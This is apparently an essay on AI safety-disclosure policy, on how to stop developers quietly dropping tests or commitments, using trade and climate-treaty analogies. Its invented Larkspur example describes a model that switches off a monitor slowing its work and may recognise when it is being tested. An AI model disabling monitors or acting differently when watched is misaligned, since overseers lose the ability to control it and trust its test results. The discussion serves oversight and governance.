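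Committing to keep trade as open as it already is seems to have some value even when the commitment opens nothing new. OECD's *The Value of Market Access and National Treatment Commitments in Services Trade* (2018) scored the World Trade Organization's services agreement and 95 regional agreements on how firmly they tied countries to their current practice. Moving from the average commitment in the WTO agreement to the average in the regional agreements was associated with 8% more trade in professional services, 10% more in financial services and 12% more in telecoms. The main estimates for computer and transport services showed no significant effect.

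These figures can't show how much a ratchet adds to a standstill. The researchers gave a standstill 50 points and a standstill with a ratchet 75, but they chose those scores in advance by spacing the categories evenly.

Countries often promise much less openness to trade in services than they practise. Egger, Francois and colleagues (2025), in *Market Access Uncertainty and Trade in Services*, attribute this to governments' reluctance to lock in their current policies. They estimate that closing the gap between promises and practice would raise world trade in services by about 12.7%. Outside the EU's single market, they found no significant effect on trade from the services agreements that countries have actually signed. This does not fit easily with the OECD's results, but both studies suggest that an agreement does little when its promises are far below current practice. Similarly, SB 53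 requires a summary of results, while Anthropic publishes a card of more than 200 pages, so Anthropic could cut most of the card without breaking the law.

The Paris Agreement on climate change has a more ambitious rule but a weaker barrier to reversal. Every five years each country submits a new pledge. UNFCCC's *2025 NDC Synthesis Report* (2025) explains that each pledge is to go beyond the last one and reflect the country's "highest possible ambition". A public registry records the pledges, so anyone can compare them. But each country writes its own pledge, and the agreement has no penalty for a weak one.

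The results so far are modest. According to the IEA's *The new round of NDCs does not imply stronger annual emissions reductions* (2026), more than 130 of the 194 parties with earlier pledges under the Paris Agreement had submitted new ones by 27 March 2026, but the new pledges don't imply faster yearly cuts than the previous round. The United States left the agreement in January 2026 and abandoned its pledges.

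The Dutch environmental agency's summary, PBL's *UNEP Emissions Gap report 2025* (2025), projects warming of 2.3–2.5°C this century if countries keep their promises, down from 2.6–2.8°C a year earlier. However, changes in method account for 0.1°C of that improvement. A ratchet on AI disclosure would face the same problem if a developer changed a test and presented the new score as progress.

### A list of every change

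Zhu proposes that developers should list each material change to a commitment and say whether it strengthens or weakens the commitment, so that readers can check the list against the text. Existing duties in California and Europe are looser, and a general statement that the company has made its requirements more flexible may satisfy both.

An entry for Google's 2025 change to its AI research threshold might read: "Removed the example of a twofold speed-up and the 2020–2024 comparison period. Direction: less specific." Google told readers only that it had "sharpened" its definitions. With such an entry, Google could still have argued that the new wording was better, but readers would have known which wording to examine.

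Publishing both a redline and a list of the important changes would be better than publishing a redline alone. Readers could use the list to find those changes and the redline to check whether the list was complete. Zhu considers a redline sufficient, but a developer could hide an important edit among hundreds of trivial ones, and in the Anthropic redline that Zhu traced in full, two of the five material changes had no direction stated.

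The EU's AI Office could start checking European frameworks without a new law. As Zhu points out, it receives every update from the companies that signed the code, so it could calculate a silent revision rate for each of them. A list doesn't stop a developer from weakening a promise, but it makes the baseline clear and helps people notice the change.

### Notice before a change takes effect

California gives developers 30 days after making a change to explain it. A stricter rule would require them to publish a proposed change some time before relying on it, as American government agencies usually do with new regulations.

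Suppose the period were 60 days. Anthropic relaxed its security standard on 14 May 2025 and released Claude Opus 4 eight days later. The old standard would have applied until mid-July, so Anthropic would have had to meet it or delay the release. The rule could exempt changes that only make a promise stricter, since there is no reason to delay those.

Comments from readers can also improve the text. After Anthropic published version 3.0 of its policy, readers pointed out two unclear passages, one in the definition of its threshold for automated research. Anthropic corrected both in version 3.1, more than five weeks after version 3.0 took effect. If it had given advance notice of the new text, it could have corrected both passages before they took effect.

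No major developer is known to have adopted a fixed notice period before ending a disclosure. Anthropic did give informal notice that it would drop one test, which covered DNA design.

### Fixed fields and standing statements

If every report had the same fields, a missing answer would be obvious. The developer would have to fill in each field or say why it hadn't, for example because it hadn't run the test, had replaced it, or was withholding the result. Some trade agreements similarly treat every service sector as open unless a country lists an exception.

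Charnock and colleagues offer a possible starting point for models used inside a company. Their table has fifteen questions on capabilities, use, safeguards and governance, including how the models score on tests of misalignment and how much of the training code a human expert reviews. They suggest reporting benchmark scores at each major internal update or every 90 days, whichever comes sooner. With a fixed schedule, a developer couldn't wait for a better result before reporting.

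*Blueprints of Trust* (Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues, 2025) proposes a minimum set of fields for all model cards and a unique identifier for each known safety hazard, similar to the public numbers that security researchers use for software flaws. A reader could then search the next report for a hazard's identifier and, if it was missing, ask what had happened to the hazard.

A developer could still fill in a field with "We conducted appropriate testing", which tells readers little, so the form would need to require a number, a date or a choice from a list. Someone other than the developers would also have to maintain the form.

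A standing statement is a simpler version for a single fact. A developer could print the same sentence in each card: "We ran every test listed in our previous card on the version we are releasing, and all the results appear here." If the sentence disappeared, readers would know to look for a gap. As with warrant canaries, this would work only if the wording and publication date stayed the same. Unlike a company under a gag order, an AI developer can normally explain why it removed the sentence. In California, it could also face a penalty for leaving the sentence in if it was materially false and concerned catastrophic risk.

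When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.5, it made a related promise to write a sabotage risk report for every later frontier model that was clearly more capable. Naming a specific model gave readers a more stable reference point than the word "frontier" alone, but Anthropic still decided what counted as clearly more capable.

### Publication by an outside evaluator

A developer can't remove a test from the public record if someone else runs it and publishes the score. Outside evaluators can also find new problems. Charnock and colleagues report that David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several vulnerabilities.

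This arrangement depends on the evaluator having access, which the developer can withdraw. Anthropic dropped a planned check of its computing power while METR was working there. An agreement that covered the next several models and let the evaluator announce when access ended would be harder to abandon quietly. METR has a limited version of that right, since it can say that Anthropic redacted material.

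Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, calls external review high-stakes and experimental in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He says the company has little recourse if a reviewer is unreasonable, because it chose the reviewer and can't discuss the confidential evidence in public. He also says it is hard to find candidates without ties to Anthropic, whose employees have many friends in AI safety and may donate to the nonprofits that would do the work. These are good reasons to test a reviewer on a few reports before giving it a permanent role, but weaker reasons to let the developer choose alone. Since April 2026, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has had the power to approve the company's choice of reviewers.

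### Contracts and securities law

A large customer could write the baseline into a purchase contract. The developer would agree to provide results from a named set of tests with each new model. If it didn't, the customer could keep using the old model or end the contract without paying a fee. Stopping disclosure would then have a financial consequence, which most voluntary arrangements lack. No known contract with a major AI developer does this for safety reports, though such contracts are rarely public. The public would benefit only if the customer insisted on publication.

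Securities law already applies to listed developers, such as Google's parent company and, since its share offering in November 2026, Anthropic. It is better suited to punishing misleading statements than silence. In 2024 the US Supreme Court held in *Macquarie v. Moab* that investors could not use a central anti-fraud rule to sue over a pure omission, though they could still sue over a half-truth, a statement made misleading by what it leaves out. A developer that told shareholders it published all its safety results would therefore risk more by hiding one than a developer that had made no such claim. But the law protects investors, and a result can matter to public safety without affecting the share price.

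### Dropping a loss-of-control test

Larkspur, the invented company, tests how often a model switches off a monitor that is slowing down its work. Its previous model, L4, did so in 3% of trials. Larkspur wants to leave the test out of the card for L5 because it thinks L5 can tell when it is being tested.

Under SB 53, Larkspur could remove the test from its framework, release L5 and publish a justification up to 30 days later. If Larkspur also had a duty to list changes, it would have to state in the justification that it had removed the test without replacing it.

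With 60 days' notice, outsiders could respond before the release. An evaluator might accept that L5 recognises the test but point out that this makes only a low score hard to trust. A high score would still be worrying, because it would mean that L5 often switched off the monitor despite knowing that someone was watching. Larkspur would then have to explain why it shouldn't run the test once more.

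A fixed field would show whether Larkspur had already run the evaluation. If Larkspur wrote "not run", readers would know that no score existed, and if it wrote "run, result withheld", they would have reason to suspect a bad score.

A rule that allowed substitution but not deletion would go furthest. Larkspur could retire the test if it introduced a new one on the same subject and ran both on both models:

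| Model | Old test | New test |
|---|---|---|
| L4 | 3% | 8% |
| L5 | 1% | 13% |

These invented results would support Larkspur's complaint about the old test, because L5 appears safer on it and more dangerous on the new one. They would also show that the problem had probably got worse. Readers would have had nothing to compare the 13% with if Larkspur had published only that figure, and the old test alone would have falsely reassured them. From the next card onwards, Larkspur could report only the new test.

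Larkspur might still choose an easy replacement, so an outside evaluator should approve it. Leaving the field blank must also have a consequence. A law could treat the card as incomplete and forbid the release until Larkspur filled in the field, which would give the company a much stronger reason to comply than a fine of at most $1 million.

### Developers may promise less

A company that can't easily withdraw a commitment has a reason to promise less in the first place. Karnofsky writes that he would have pushed for a "far less ambitious" first policy if he had known how people would react to later changes. Anthropic's separate compliance framework contains far fewer obligations than its voluntary policy did, which suggests that companies do promise less when the text binds them. Similarly, according to *The commitment/flexibility tradeoff in trade agreements*, smaller countries often promise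 maximum tariffs well above those they charge, which leaves them room to raise tariffs later.

Karnofsky wants some friction when Anthropic revises its policy, though less than there was for version 3.0, which took about a year. He thinks "it should be hard to change good policies for bad reasons", but not that every policy should be hard to change. In the discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* on the forum LessWrong, one reader answered that a company hasn't committed to anything if it can change the commitment at any time. Another wrote that people had made career decisions based on the promise to pause. Karnofsky replied that he had seen few specific examples.

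His experience is a stronger argument against locking in a promise to pause than against locking in disclosure. A pause could ruin a company, whereas publishing a score usually does much less harm. He also says that after Anthropic published a report on its safeguards in 2025, employees who considered changing the safeguards often pointed out that the company would have to explain the change in the next update. This discouraged them from increasing risk without ruling out any particular change.

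Rules that make disclosure hard to reverse can still let a company suspend it under set conditions. In *Does Flexibility Promote Cooperation?*, Kucik and Reinhardt (2008) studied countries with a legal mechanism for imposing extra duties on unfairly cheap imports, the main way to suspend a tariff promise under world trade rules. After accounting for countries' choice of whether to have this mechanism, they found that those with one were more likely to join the World Trade Organization, promised tighter limits on tariffs and charged lower tariffs. AI companies differ from governments, but they have a similar incentive to promise more when they can suspend a promise.

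Suppose a developer gains 2 units of reputation by publishing a new test, but thinks there is a 30% chance that the test will become a useless burden. If that happened and it could never stop publishing, it would lose 10 units. The expected loss is 0.3 × 10 = 3, so it doesn't publish. If it can stop and lose only 4 units, the expected loss falls to 0.3 × 4 = 1.2, and publishing becomes worthwhile.

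Making a test easy to drop also helps a developer with something to hide. If a bad score would do the developer 6 units of harm and dropping the test would do 4, it would rather drop the test. Dropping a test therefore has to be easy when the test is outdated and hard when the score is embarrassing. Requiring the developer to publish a final run helps, because it can then retire the test but can't hide the current model's score.

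Another option is to have an outside body set the baseline, so that a developer can't lower it by promising less. Gallagher points to American accounting, where a nonprofit board writes the standards and the Securities and Exchange Commission oversees it. She argues that auditors alone wouldn't be enough, because a company could easily pass an audit against a weak framework it wrote itself. No equivalent board exists for AI, and the members of one would need enough technical knowledge to keep up with developers without depending on them for jobs or funding.

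### Tests go out of date

A strict rule against dropping disclosures could force developers to keep running tests that now provide little information. Charnock and colleagues note that two benchmarks they recommend may already be close to saturation, the point where the best models score too high for the benchmark to distinguish between them.

Anthropic had a version of this problem under its first policy. In 2024 it replaced some placeholder tests of autonomy with ones it considered better, then found that the policy could be read as requiring a formal amendment first. It also finished a round of evaluations three days after a three-month deadline because its staff were improving their methods. Anthropic responded by extending the interval to six months, which gave it time for better work but was a much larger concession than a three-day delay required.

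Substitution deals with most outdated tests, and sunset dates can deal with others. A field would expire after, say, two years unless the body in charge of the form renewed it. Because the date would be set before anyone knew the results for the models on sale at that date, readers could infer little from the test's disappearance. But a useful field might lapse because nobody got round to renewing it. A safer version would require the body to publish its reasons before letting a field on severe risks expire.

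### Commitments can move or change meaning

A developer may keep a promise in some form while making it harder to find or enforce. In revisions that developers had explained, Zhu found eight commitments that had moved to a companion document or a non-binding section. The explanations didn't mention six of those moves. In version 3.0, for example, Anthropic moved its commitments on security audits to its compliance framework, but its explanation didn't connect those commitments to the framework.

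A rule against withdrawing disclosures should apply to a subject, such as tests of whether a model evades monitoring, rather than to a particular document. The developer could move the results to a new document if it left a link and the new document was just as public and binding. Otherwise the move would count as a withdrawal. Permanent identifiers would make it easier to check whether results had been moved or withdrawn.

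Redefinition is harder to prevent. A developer could keep the heading "loss of control" but fill it with easier tests, or avoid disclosure by calling a major release a preview. Running the old and new tests together would show whether the new ones are easier. The disclosure rule should apply as soon as outsiders can use the model, whatever the developer calls the release.

### Some information is dangerous to publish

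A detailed account of a safeguard may help someone defeat it, and a result that is harmless to publish now may become dangerous once models are more capable. A rule that made disclosure hard to reverse and allowed no redaction would either cause harm or lead developers to stop writing things down.

Charnock and colleagues suggest publishing summaries, delaying sensitive details, and giving the rest to regulators or trusted outsiders under confidentiality agreements. A ratchet could similarly let a developer move an answer from public to confidential, as long as the developer kept the field in its public report and named who had received the full answer. For example, Larkspur might publish "test run; result above our warning level; details filed with the regulator" without describing how L5 had disabled the monitor.

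Confidential filing still leaves everyone but the regulator without the information, and the regulator may lack the staff to read it or may not want a dispute with an important company. Each confidential entry could have a review date, after which the developer would have to publish it or give the regulator a new reason for keeping it secret. A developer might be able to publish details of a software flaw once users had installed the fix, but details that could help someone make a biological weapon might have to stay confidential indefinitely.
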